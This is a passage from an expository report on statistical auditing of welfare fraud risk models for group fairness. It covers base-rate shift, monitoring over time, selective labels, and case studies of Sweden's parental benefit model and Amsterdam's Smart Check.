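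Finally, the agency can change the rules or the threshold. A new income limit changes which claims count as wrong. Lowering the threshold flags more people in every group, though rarely by the same amount. The effect of a new threshold is the easiest to predict, because the agency can apply it to old scores and count the flags before switching.

### When one group's base rate doubles

Suppose a model catches 60% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, in both groups. At a base rate of 10%, it flags 60 of the 100 wrong claims and 90 of the 900 correct ones among 1,000 claimants from either group. The flag rate is 15%, and 40% of the flags are right. If group B's base rate then rises to 20%, the model flags 120 of the 200 wrong claims and 80 of the 800 correct ones. Group B's flag rate is now 20%, and 60% of its flags are right.

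| Measure | Both groups before, and group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Flag rate | 15% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 40% |
| False positive share | 9% | 8% |

The model and its two error rates have not changed. An audit that found equal flag rates last year would now find an impact ratio of 1.33, above the 1.25 limit of the inverted four-fifths rule. An audit of the false discovery rate would find that the model had become unfair to group A, whose flags are now wrong more often. Amsterdam's measure, the false positive share, also changes, but by only one percentage point.

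Whether group B has a complaint depends on the purpose of the audit. Honest people in group B face the same 10% chance of a wrongful investigation as before. But a larger share of the group is now investigated, and a lawyer could cite the flag rate to argue that a neutral practice puts the group at a disadvantage.

### Error rates hold and flag rates drift

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that the pattern in the table holds generally. They assume that each group's base rate may change, but that the features of wrong claims and the features of correct claims each keep the same distribution within the group. Because the model's scores depend only on the features, the share of wrong claims that score above the threshold stays the same in each group, as does the share of correct claims. A model that satisfies equalized odds, meaning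 equal detection rates and equal false positive rates across groups, therefore continues to satisfy it.

The flag rate mixes the two error rates in proportions set by the base rate b:

flag rate = b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate.

In the example, the detection rate is 50 percentage points higher than the false positive rate, so each one-point increase in the base rate raises the flag rate by half a point. The false discovery rate also depends on the base rate, but nonlinearly, so a small change in the base rate can change it a lot.

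Asiaee and Aryan also show that a useful model with equal flag rates at one set of base rates will almost never have them at another. The flag rates stay equal only if the changes in base rates happen to shift both by the same amount. For example, if the gap between detection rate and false positive rate is 50 points in group A and 25 in group B, group B's base rate would have to move exactly twice as many points as group A's. Asiaee and Aryan add that equal flag rates survive when both base rates change in the same proportion, but under their formula this is true only if the groups' false positive rates were also equal.

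In the simulated data, the gap in error rates stayed at about three points however far the base rates moved, while the gap in flag rates grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points. These shifts satisfy the paper's condition by design, so the simulation checks the algebra but doesn't show how often real populations behave this way.

The condition can fail in several ways, one of which is a change in the mix of people inside a group. Suppose the model flags 5% of honest long-settled immigrants and 25% of honest recent arrivals. If recent arrivals are a quarter of the honest people in group B, the group's false positive rate is 10%. If their share rises to half, the rate rises to 15%, although the model treats both kinds of people as it did before.

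The result also fails under a fixed budget, because it assumes a fixed threshold. If the two groups in the example each have 500 claimants, the model flags 150 people before the change and 175 after it. An agency that can investigate only 150 has to raise the threshold, which changes the error rates in both groups, including the one whose base rate stayed the same.

Under their condition, Asiaee and Aryan can also estimate how a model performs on new claimants before anyone has investigated them. The auditor takes the error rates from old cases and solves the formula for the base rate, b. If group B's flag rate rises from 15% to 20%, the formula gives a new base rate of (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 20%, which means the model is finding more wrong claims. But a flag rate of 20% is equally consistent with a base rate that is still 10%, if the features have changed their meaning so that the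 model now wrongly flags 15.6% of honest people instead of 10%. An auditor can't distinguish these two cases from flag rates alone, and investigation results help only partly when outcomes are known only for the people someone chose to investigate.

An agency that must keep flag rates equal can recompute a separate threshold for each group. On the Adult census data, this cut the gap in flag rates from 18.9 percentage points to 1.3 but lowered the model's accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In the simulated data, it also raised the gap in error rates from about 3 points to about 15. The agency would also have to justify treating people with the same score differently because of their group, which is awkward when the purpose is to remove discrimination.

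Error rates are steadier under one kind of change, which helps an auditor who has to rely on last year's data, but they can still be the wrong measure for a given legal question. Asiaee and Aryan warn against using base rates to explain away unfairness that has other causes.

### A threshold borrowed from another population

Regulators like fixed thresholds, such as the four-fifths rule, because anyone can check whether a system meets them. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an auditor sets the pass mark in one population and uses it in another. The researchers simulated cities, which let them decide in advance whether each system would be fair and then count the audit's mistakes.

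Each city has 800 residents and a protected group concentrated in some neighborhoods. The audit matches people with similar merit and looks for pairs in which the person from the neighborhood with more of the protected group got the worse outcome. It gives more weight to close matches and to large differences between the neighborhoods. Even a fair system scores above zero, because chance alone produces some such pairs.

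The researchers first simulated 2,000 fair cities in which outcomes depended only on merit, and set the threshold so that 5% of them would fail. They then applied that threshold to fair cities in which bad outcomes also clustered in certain areas for reasons unrelated to the protected group, such as a factory closing. An audit using each neighborhood's true makeup declared 21.0% of these fair cities unfair, and a more realistic audit using estimates of the makeup declared 9.2% unfair.

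Alternatively, the auditor can calibrate on the audited city by fitting a model of what a fair system would do there, allowing some geographic clustering, and using it to simulate 499 sets of outcomes for the same residents. The city fails only if its score is in about the top 5% of the simulated scores. With this calibration, the false alarm rate fell from 21.0% to 6.2% for the audit given the makeup and from 9.2% to 3.4% for the audit that estimated it.

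After calibration, the realistic audit caught 22.4% of unfair cities, down from 27.4%, and the audit with perfect knowledge caught 43.8%, down from 68.4%. Some of the lost detections were weak evidence of unfairness, because a threshold that fails many fair cities will also fail many unfair ones. Two cities chosen to illustrate the problem show both kinds of error.

| | Fair city | Unfair city |
|---|---|---|
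| Audit score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with the borrowed threshold | unfair | passes |
| Verdict with the city's own threshold | passes | unfair |

The borrowed threshold still failed many fair cities when samples were larger. In the audits with perfect knowledge, it failed 25.0% of fair cities with 400 residents, 21.0% with 800 and 17.8% with 1,600. A fair city's score varies for two reasons. One is luck in individual outcomes, which averages out as cities grow. The standard deviation from this source fell from 0.0046 with 400 residents to 0.0023 with 1,600. The other is that areas with bad outcomes sometimes happen to overlap the protected group's neighborhoods. Adding residents does not change where these areas are, so the standard deviation from this source barely fell, from 0.0050 to 0.0046. A fair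 city with a large chance overlap has a high score at any size, and a bigger audit only measures that score more precisely.

The modest improvement with size is partly an artifact of the threshold, which the researchers set on cities of 800 residents and reused for the other sizes. A rough calculation from their standard deviations suggests that resetting it for each size would have made the false alarm rate rise with size, to about 30% at 1,600 residents.

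Measures that cannot be negative, such as the largest gap among many subgroups, average above zero even when the groups' true rates are equal, because chance differences do not cancel out. A simple difference between two flag rates is less exposed to this problem, since it averages zero when the true rates are equal. But a change in base rates can still push an unchanged model past a fixed tolerance on flag rates, such as a five-point limit.

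Calibrating on the audited population requires someone to decide how much geographic clustering a fair system may show. When Jafta and colleagues allowed none, the audit with perfect knowledge failed 15.9% of fair cities. When they allowed very fine patterns, the fair model absorbed the discrimination too, and detection fell from 46.6% to 14.6%. They want regulators to fix this choice before seeing the outcomes, since an auditor who chooses afterwards could get almost any verdict. The realistic audit at its recommended setting catches only about one unfair city in five, so a pass is weak evidence of fairness. The simulations compare places, not years, but a threshold set on 2022 claimants and applied to 2026 claimants is borrowed in much the same way.

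### Checking every month

Because populations change, one audit at launch isn't enough, and agencies are often told to monitor their models. But repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper, gives the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers test at the 5% level each time they add a batch of patients. It is 8% with two looks at the data, 14% with five, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. Someone who never stops looking will eventually get a false alarm. Testing each month's cases separately is worse, with a 46% chance of a false alarm within a year.

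Software that tests after every new record can raise many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on monitoring the grades that language models give to other systems' output, reran an ordinary test over a rolling window after every observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous checking raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and still detected between 83% and 100% of the real changes.

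A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each point in time, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built fairness monitors of this kind and compared them with monitors whose intervals are valid only at one time point chosen in advance. The intervals valid at all times are always at least as wide. With a confidence sequence, an auditor doesn't need to know in advance how many checks there will be. An auditor who knows there will be exactly twelve can get a similar guarantee from the Bonferroni correction, which makes each interval about 46% wider.

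Many of these methods are based on a running product. Suppose an agency flags 10% of the majority, and an auditor wants to know whether the rate for a small group is 15%. A person in the group is 1.5 times as likely to be flagged if the rate is 15% as if it is 10%, and 0.944 times as likely not to be flagged. The auditor multiplies these numbers together as the cases come in and raises an alarm if the product reaches 20. If the true rate is 10%, the product tends to shrink, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the auditor watches.

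With 40 cases a month and a true rate of 15%, a typical month has 6 flags and multiplies the product by about 1.6. I calculate that the product reaches 20 within about five months half the time and within nine months 80% of the time. A single one-sided test planned in advance would reach 80% power after a little over six months, so being able to check the results at any time adds nearly three months.

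Earlier results continue to affect the product, so it can be slow to rise after a change. If the rate is 10% for a year and then jumps to 15%, the product will have shrunk to about 0.005 by the time of the jump, and a typical run then needs about 17 months to reach 20.

CUSUM, a method from factory quality control, forgets the good months. It keeps a running total S of how far the gap exceeds its normal level m plus some slack κ, and never lets the total fall below zero:

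S(now) = max(0, S(before) + gap − m − κ).

If the normal gap is two points and the slack is one, a gap of five points adds two to the total each period, so an alarm set at six goes off in the third period. However, a CUSUM left running will eventually raise a false alarm, so users describe it by the average time it runs before that happens.

*KAISEN* ran a CUSUM monitor on simulated hospital data, with 1,200 patients in each period and a jump in the fairness gap halfway through. The middle of three alarm settings caught 40 of 48 jumps, on average two and a half periods late, and raised 27 false alarms. A stricter setting raised only 11 false alarms but caught 38 jumps. At the middle setting, all the false alarms came from one of the three simulated patient populations, and 7 of the 8 missed jumps came from another. The monitor set each population's alarm level using that population's early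 data, but the noisiest population got the highest level, which hid its jumps. As with the pass mark in Jafta's cities, an alarm level tuned on one population didn't work on another.

Other recent results also indicate that CUSUM works when the change is large and lasting. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) found few false alarms and short delays for permanent drops in a subgroup's detection rate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) simulated a gradual return of unfairness in 21 combinations of model and dataset. Nine were over or nearly over the limit at launch and triggered an alarm within two steps. Five triggered one seven or eight steps into the change, and seven never did. The researchers chose the size of each simulated change, so these counts describe the monitor more than the models.

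*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents an audit that stops as soon as the data clearly support compliance or violation. When the true fairness gap was close to the tolerance (the largest gap that counts as compliant), the audit often ran out of cases without reaching a verdict.

Monitoring can also help to separate a change in how often an outcome occurs from a change in who is likelier to have it. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) follows models that predict which American mortgage holders will repay early. When interest rates fall, far more people refinance, which raises the total without necessarily changing who is likelier to do it. Xu therefore runs two monitors. One tracks how many loans are repaid early. The other takes each month's total as given and checks only whether the loans with higher scores are still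 the ones being repaid. It keeps a running product and raises an alarm at 20.

From 2016 to 2025, the first monitor raised an alarm for both models in the test and the second for neither. A separate rule for detecting changes in the link between scores and repayments raised an alarm in April 2018 for a model not retrained since 2015. This rule gives weaker protection against false alarms, with a guaranteed average of only 20 months between them if nothing changes. Xu also found that the metrics on ordinary dashboards vary a lot by chance. Simulated months with an unchanged link reproduced 70% of the variance in a regularly retrained model's monthly AUC.

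A benefits agency could run a pair of monitors like this for each group to find out whether a gap came from base rates or from a model that had stopped working for one group. But an agency learns which claims were wrong only among those it checks, whereas a lender eventually learns which loans were repaid. Xu also had 20,000 loans a month and skipped any month with fewer than five repayments. A group with 40 claims a month and a 10% base rate has about four wrong claims to find each month.

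### How far back to look

Detecting a difference between flag rates of 15% and 10% takes about 429 people from a small group when the auditor has ten times as many from the majority (see the section on sample size). A group with 40 cases a month reaches 429 after about eleven months. By then the average case is five months old, and the population may have changed. The wait is impractical for the false discovery rate, which is calculated only from flagged people, because collecting 429 of them at six flags a month takes about six years.

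Suppose the small group's flag rate was steady at 10% until ten months ago and has since risen by half a percentage point a month, to 15% today. The majority's rate has stayed at 10%, and the auditor knows it exactly. The table shows what an audit today would find using different amounts of past data.

| Months of data | Cases | Average estimate | Standard error | Chance of detecting a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
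| 1 | 40 | 15.0% | 5.6 points | 14% |
| 3 | 120 | 14.5% | 3.2 points | 29% |
| 6 | 240 | 13.8% | 2.2 points | 39% |
| 12 | 480 | 12.3% | 1.5 points | 33% |
| 24 | 960 | 11.1% | 1.0 points | 20% |

With one month of data, the estimate is right on average but too noisy to use. Extending the window to two years makes the estimate precise, but it then describes a rate the group no longer has. Windows of around seven or eight months work best, but they detect the gap only about 40% of the time. If the rate had been 15% all along, twelve months of data would have detected the gap 87% of the time. Adding older data can't make up the difference, because it doesn't measure the group's current rate.

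Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, find that the best window of past data gets shorter as the population changes faster. The error from old data grows in proportion to the window's length, while the error from noise shrinks in inverse proportion to its square root. Balancing the two makes the best length proportional to the speed of change to the power −2/3, so if a population changes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long.

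An auditor seldom knows the speed of change, so Han and colleagues propose a rule that estimates it. For each possible window, the rule compares the average with the average of every shorter window. If two averages differ by more than their combined margins of error, the rule treats the excess as evidence that the older data are misleading. It then picks the window for which this excess plus the margin of error is smallest. They prove that the result is as good, up to constant and logarithmic factors, as if the auditor had known the speed of change.

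Those factors matter when a group has 40 cases a month. In the table, the 6-month and 24-month estimates differ by 2.6 points on average, while their ordinary 95% margins add up to more than 6 points. The rule would usually detect no change and use the full two years, which gives the most outdated estimate in the table. The rule suits an agency with thousands of cases a month, but such an agency could also see the change on a simple chart.

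Down-weighting old cases is a compromise between keeping them and dropping them. If each month's cases count three-quarters as much as the next month's, recent cases dominate the estimate but older ones still contribute. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (Nagler, Brock and Palm, 2026) gives the effective sample size of such an average as (2 − η)/η, where η is the weight on the newest observation. Here η is 0.25, so the effective sample size is 7 months, or 280 cases in the example, even if the agency has thirty years of records.

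Under steady change, this average has the same noise and lag as a plain 7-month window. It reacts sooner to a sudden change because the newest month gets 25% of the weight instead of 14%. But 13% of the weight still falls on cases more than seven months old, which a plain window would have dropped. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025), on forecasting demand for rarely sold goods, finds that the best rate of forgetting follows the same two-thirds power as the best window.

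Short windows therefore suit an agency that expects sudden changes, such as a new benefit rule, and can start the window on the date of the change. Long windows suit groups whose circumstances are stable, and down-weighting older data suits slow drift that nobody can date. An auditor can also compare the groups month by month, as the Mantel-Haenszel method does, so that any change the two groups share cancels out. The comparison still reflects drift that affects one group more than the other, which is the drift a fairness audit is meant to examine.

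*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) shows that a monitor can estimate how fair a system has been over a finite run of decisions without assuming anything about how the system's environment changes, but cannot estimate its long-run fairness without such assumptions. An agency can therefore estimate how fairly it treated last year's claimants, but to say anything about next year's it has to assume a limit on how fast the group can change. With 40 cases a month, the data will rarely show that this limit was wrong. The auditor should therefore state the limit and the time window it implies before seeing the results, and report estimates from a shorter and a longer window alongside the main one.

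## When outcomes are known only for people who were investigated

A longer window gives an auditor more claims, but it doesn't show whether the claims that nobody investigated were wrong. An agency finds out whether a claim is wrong by investigating it, and it investigates only the claims that a caseworker or a model selects. Researchers call the resulting outcomes selective labels. They cover only a sample of claims, and people in one group may have been much more likely to be included than people in another.

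### How the gaps arise

Suppose caseworkers have for years chosen which claims to check by hand, and the agency has recorded whether each checked claim was correct. It has no results for unchecked claims. The agency trains a model on the recorded results and uses it to choose which claims to check next year. It then uses the new results to retrain and audit the model, so the caseworkers' original choices affect both the retraining and the audit.

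Suppose two groups make mistakes equally often. Caseworkers check group B three times as often as group A, choosing people at random within each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims, including those nobody finds | 100 | 100 |
| Claims checked | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong claims found | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong claims found, per claimant | 1% | 3% |
| Wrong claims found, per check | 10% | 10% |

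A developer who treats unchecked claims as correct will train the model on rates of 1% and 3%, and group B will look three times as risky. If the agency then divides next year's 400 checks in proportion to the mistakes it found, group A gets 100 and group B gets 300, and the results are the same again. An auditor who makes the same assumption will conclude that group B's higher flag rate reflects its higher risk. The agency could repeat this for decades without learning that the groups are alike.

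Training only on checked claims would solve the problem in this example only because the caseworkers chose claims at random. If they checked group A only when something looked odd but checked group B routinely, they might find 30 wrong claims in 100 checks of group A and 30 in 300 checks of group B. Group B, which they check too often, would then look safer. The direction of the bias depends on how the caseworkers chose claims and how the developer handled the unchecked ones, and an auditor can't determine either from the stored results.

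### What an auditor can still compute

Selective labels do not affect the flag rate. An auditor can also compute the false discovery rate and the false positive share if the agency investigated every flag. If officials drop the weaker flags before investigating, the false discovery rate covers only the flags they kept.

The false positive rate and the detection rate also depend on the number of missed cases, which are wrong claims among people the model did not flag. Without any information about those people, an auditor has to assume a range for that number. In the opening section's invented agency, the model flagged 48 of 200 claimants in group B, and 30 of the flags were right. If between 0% and 10% of the other 152 claims are wrong, the false positive rate is between 10.6% and 11.6%, but the detection rate could be anywhere from 66% to 100%.

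Rough assumptions can therefore be good enough for the false positive rate when few claims are wrong. Under the same assumption, group A's rate is between 9.6% and 10.5%, so, sampling error aside, group B's is higher wherever the true rates fall in their ranges. If up to 30% of unflagged claims could be wrong, group A's range becomes 9.6% to 13.1% and group B's becomes 10.6% to 14.5%. These ranges overlap, so the auditor can't tell which group's rate is higher.

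### Checking some people at random

The remedy is to investigate a random sample of all claimants, whatever their scores, using the same procedure as for other investigations, much as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does with its control group. The auditor can then use the sample to estimate each group's base rate and, from that, how many cases were missed.

A random sample can contain too few wrong claims to audit a small group. If 5% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 wrong ones. A group that makes up 6% of claimants contributes about 60 people, 3 of them with wrong claims if the group has the same 5% rate. The 95% interval for the group's base rate then runs from 1% to 14%, and a detection rate calculated from three people is almost meaningless. Finding 50 wrong claims in this group would take about 16,700 random checks across all claimants.

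An agency can instead sample the small group more heavily, for example by drawing 500 people from it and 500 from everyone else, and weight the results to match the population. The sample then includes about 25 wrong claims from the small group instead of 3. But the agency investigates members of the small group at a far higher rate than everyone else, which is the harm the audit is supposed to measure. It also has to know who belongs to the group before it draws the sample.

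Another option is to check each unflagged claim with a known probability that rises with its score, and to weight each result by one over that probability. This finds more wrong claims per check. However, a claim with a 1-in-50 chance of being checked counts as 50 claims, so one unexpected mistake among the low scores can change the estimate a lot.

Random checks prevent less in wrong payments than targeted ones, and Swedish data give an estimate of the difference. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays a benefit to parents who stay home with a sick child, and it checks some applications with the employer and the childcare provider. *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (Arnek and Lovén 2018), the agency's own study of wrong payments, estimates that in 2017 a random check prevented about 500 kronor in wrong payments on average, and a check chosen by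 the agency's risk model about 1,400. Replacing 1,000 targeted checks with random ones would therefore cost about 900,000 kronor, compared with the roughly 28 million that targeted checks saved that year. In addition, about two-thirds of the people in the random sample went through a check despite having made no mistake.

The agency checked 93,150 randomly chosen applications in 2013 but only 1,065 in 2017, after it had moved most of its checks to the risk model. A group that accounts for 6% of applications would have contributed about 5,600 cases to the first sample and 64 to the second. The agency had no random samples for another of its schemes, which reimburses employers for high sick pay costs. *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023), a report by Sweden's social insurance inspectorate, notes that this makes the scheme's selection profile hard to evaluate. The agency considered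 the profile accurate but had not followed it up further.

### The Swedish parental benefit model

The 2017 random checks made possible one of the few outside audits of a fraud model to include outcomes for people the model did not choose. In October 2021, journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked the agency about its risk models, and it refused to answer. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024), published with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, describes three more years of requests, most of them refused, and two court cases. When the reporters asked for figures that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, it declared them confidential.

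They got the data from the inspectorate, ISF, which had examined the parental benefit model in 2018 and concluded that it did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected that conclusion. The agency had refused to release the data, but the inspectorate still had the dataset and provided it on request.

The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and includes the result of each investigation. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were a random sample. The reporters received five versions of the dataset, each broken down by one characteristic, such as sex or foreign background (being born abroad or having two parents born abroad). They could not link the versions to test how the model treated women with a foreign background.

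To calculate false positive rates, Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* scales the random sample up to all 977,730 recipients. Men made up 43.94% of the sample, which implies about 430,000 male recipients. Multiplying that number by the share of sampled men without mistakes gives an estimate of how many men made none. The false positive rate for men is the number of men the model wrongly flagged divided by this estimate. Arnek and Lovén count only 904,248 applicants that year, but the total doesn't affect the ratios between groups' rates.

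| Comparison | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of false positive rates | Whose flags were right more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 1.5 | 1.7 | Men, by a factor of 1.08 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | Foreign background, 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 | 3 | No degree, 1.19 |
| Income below to above the median | 3.0 | 3 | Below the median, 1.09 |

The evidence of unequal treatment is strongest for women. In the random sample, women were no more likely than men to have made mistakes. Yet the model selected women more often, flagged a larger share of those who had made no mistakes, and was wrong about a larger share of those it flagged. The sample had about 460 men and 590 women, so the margin of error on the gap between their mistake rates is about six percentage points. For selection to match risk, the mistake rate would have had to be about 40% for women and 27%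 for men, and the sample is large enough to rule out a gap that wide.

More frequent mistakes account for part, but not all, of the higher flag rate for people with a foreign background. If they had made mistakes as often as everyone else, the greater accuracy of their flags would have brought the ratio of false positive rates down to about 1.8. The actual ratio of 2.4 implies that the random checks found mistakes considerably more often in this group. However, the group's share of the people selected was still larger than its share of the mistakes in the random sample.

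The model also missed nearly everyone who had made a mistake. About a third of the random sample had errors, which suggests that more than 300,000 recipients in the whole population did. The model found roughly 3,000 of them, so any comparison of detection rates is between numbers near 1%.

The agency's evidence that the model beat random selection is also weaker than it seems. Arnek and Lovén report mistakes in 34% of randomly checked applications and among 64% of the people the model selected. These percentages are not comparable, because the agency checked about two and a half applications for each person it targeted and about one for each person in the random sample. If every application had the same independent 34% chance of containing a mistake, checking two and a half per person would find at least one mistake for about 64% of people. The real effect of the extra checks is smaller,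 because the same people tend to repeat their mistakes. The money saved per check shows that the model did better than chance.

### How the agency judged its own model

The agency didn't dispute the design or findings of the reporters' analysis. It argued that being selected for investigation doesn't disadvantage people, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That is hard to accept when an investigation can hold up the payment. People wrongly flagged have complained of delays and legal hurdles, according to Amnesty International, which in 2024 called for an end to the system.

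The agency also had its own fairness procedure, which the reporters obtained and applied to the 2017 data. The agency first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If the group fails, the agency then compares its share of the people selected with its share of the correct flags, and allows a difference of up to 10 points. If the group fails again, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency may use the model anyway.

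Only people with higher education failed the first step, because their share had halved, but they passed the second, so the model would have gone into use unchanged. The first step's limit is very loose. Men's share of the people selected could fall from 44% to 22% before the test failed, leaving about 3.6 women for every man. The second step's weakness matters more for small groups. A group that makes up less than 10% of the people selected can't lose more than 10 percentage points, so it would pass even if every flag on its members were wrong.

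Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse article. The agency withdrew the model that summer, and in November IMY closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). A spokesperson quoted in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* gave a different reason for the withdrawal, which was to check whether the model complied with the EU's AI regulation. The agency had no plans to bring it back because it now receives absence data from employers.

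Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), an audit of seven agencies by Sweden's national audit office, found that they seldom look for ethnic discrimination in their own decisions unless someone complains. The Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) had compared refusal rates for people born in Sweden and abroad several times, but not to look for discrimination. The government accepted the criticism and asked the Equality Ombudsman to support the agencies. Meanwhile, Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes plans to expand the agency's use of data and AI, partly to identify risks earlier. Better data may well help the agency find mistakes more accurately, but it would still need random checks to show that it finds them equally well for every group.

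### The investigator's verdict

An auditor can use a random sample to estimate what investigators would conclude if they investigated everyone. Those conclusions are reliable only if investigators judge correctly and to the same standard in every group. Suppose that 10% of claims are wrong in both groups, and that investigators find all of them but also mark 10% of group B's correct claims as wrong. Group B's base rate would then be measured as 19%, even in a perfectly random sample. A model trained on these results will learn to repeat the investigators' mistakes, and the audit will count those mistakes as correct predictions.

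In the Swedish records, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Random checks of parents' applications found errors in 9.9% of them in 2014 and 34.7% in 2015. Arnek and Lovén attribute most of the rise to the agency's decision to record every error, however small, from 2015. In the 2017 sample, 34% of applications contained some error, about 27% would have led to a wrong payment, and about 23% to a payment that was wrong by a day or more. If one group mostly gets a few hours wrong and another several days, which group looks riskier depends on which errors are counted.

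Judging intent is even less certain. Arnek and Lovén could not tell which errors were deliberate. According to Lighthouse Reports, the agency's fraud estimates counted any application in the random sample with at least two wrong days as fraud. Nearly a quarter of the applications with errors met that threshold, but just over 6% would have met a threshold of four days. In the sick pay scheme, the most common reason for refusing an employer after a manual review was that the employer had not answered the agency's request for more information. Employers may have several reasons for not answering, so a model trained on those refusals would partly predict which employers don't reply.

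Random checks can also miss errors that neither an employer nor a childcare provider can confirm. Arnek and Lovén estimate wrong payments of the parental benefit in 2017 at 898 million kronor, which they think is probably too low. A government commission estimated 1,426 million for the same year, according to Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2023).

An agency can test its labels by having a second investigator decide a sample of the cases without seeing the first decision or the claimant's group. Amsterdam had some flagged cases reinvestigated, as the next section describes. Agreement between the two investigators shows that they apply the same standard, but they may share a prejudice.

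### Comparing how often checks find something

When there is no random sample, auditors often compare hit rates, the share of investigations in each group that find something wrong. This is the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for lending and hiring. If checks on one group find nothing more often, those checks were probably based on weaker suspicion.

For example, a 2023 study by Öström and colleagues, which Riksrevisionen cites, found that Swedish police drug cases ended with the conclusion that no crime had taken place about 30% of the time when the suspect's mother was born in Africa or south-west Asia, and about 15% of the time when she was born in a Nordic country. The outcome test would count this as evidence that the police need less reason to suspect the first group.

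The test has a known failure, called infra-marginality. Bias affects the threshold, the lowest level of suspicion at which someone gets checked, but the hit rate is an average over everyone at or above it. Suppose caseworkers check anyone whose claim has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In group A, 100 people have a 30% chance and 100 have a 90% chance, so the hit rate is 60%. In group B, 100 people have a 30% chance and 20 have a 90% chance, so the hit rate is 40%. The test suggests bias against group B, although both groups face the same threshold.

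Comparing hit rates can also miss a difference in thresholds. Suppose caseworkers keep the 30% threshold for group A but investigate people in group B from 20%. If they investigate 150 people at 30% risk and 50 at 70% in group A, and 100 at 20% and 50 at 80% in group B, the hit rate is 40% in both groups.

The Swedish benefit data show the same ambiguity. By the outcome test, the model was biased against women, because flags on women were wrong more often, and too lenient towards people with a foreign background, because flags on them were right more often. Yet it flagged people with a foreign background two and a half times as often as everyone else. Their test result probably reflects how risk was spread within each group more than how the model treated them.

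Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel designed the threshold test for this problem in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2017). It estimates the spread of risk in each group and the threshold that officials apply to that group, from the share of people they search and the share of searches that find something. These two numbers can't determine both the threshold and the spread of risk for one group in one place, so the method combines data from many places and assumes that groups differ in a similar way across them. The researchers applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and showed that the simple outcome test could mislead in practice.

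The threshold test still relies on an assumed distribution of risk, which nobody can observe directly, and on the assumption that the recorded outcomes are accurate. If investigators examine group B more closely and find more trivial errors, group B's hit rate rises and both tests will understate the bias against it. An agency with one office and a few dozen checks in a small group has too little data to estimate a threshold.

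When a model selects the people to investigate, an auditor with access to the scores can use a more direct method, because the threshold is known. The auditor compares the hit rates of people just above the threshold in each group, since their average hit rate is close to the hit rate at the threshold itself. If only ten people in a small group score just above the threshold and five of their claims turn out to be wrong, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from 19% to 81%.

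## Welfare fraud models in Amsterdam and Rotterdam

Amsterdam and Rotterdam gave reporters much more access than the Swedish agency, which fought for years to keep outsiders away from its records. Amsterdam tested its welfare model for the reporters against the results of real investigations, but showed them no individual records. Rotterdam gave them its model and code and, by accident, the records it had trained the model on, but not the results of the investigations.

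### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. It was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications go to the investigations department. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them to end in rejection. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 features included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file.

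For Smart Check, Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so an official can see how much each fact raised or lowered the score. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) says that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check treated groups differently even though it used neither.

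A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that an algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### The first test

Amsterdam ran its first model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Human experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This "pre-pilot" compared groups by nationality, sex, age and other characteristics.

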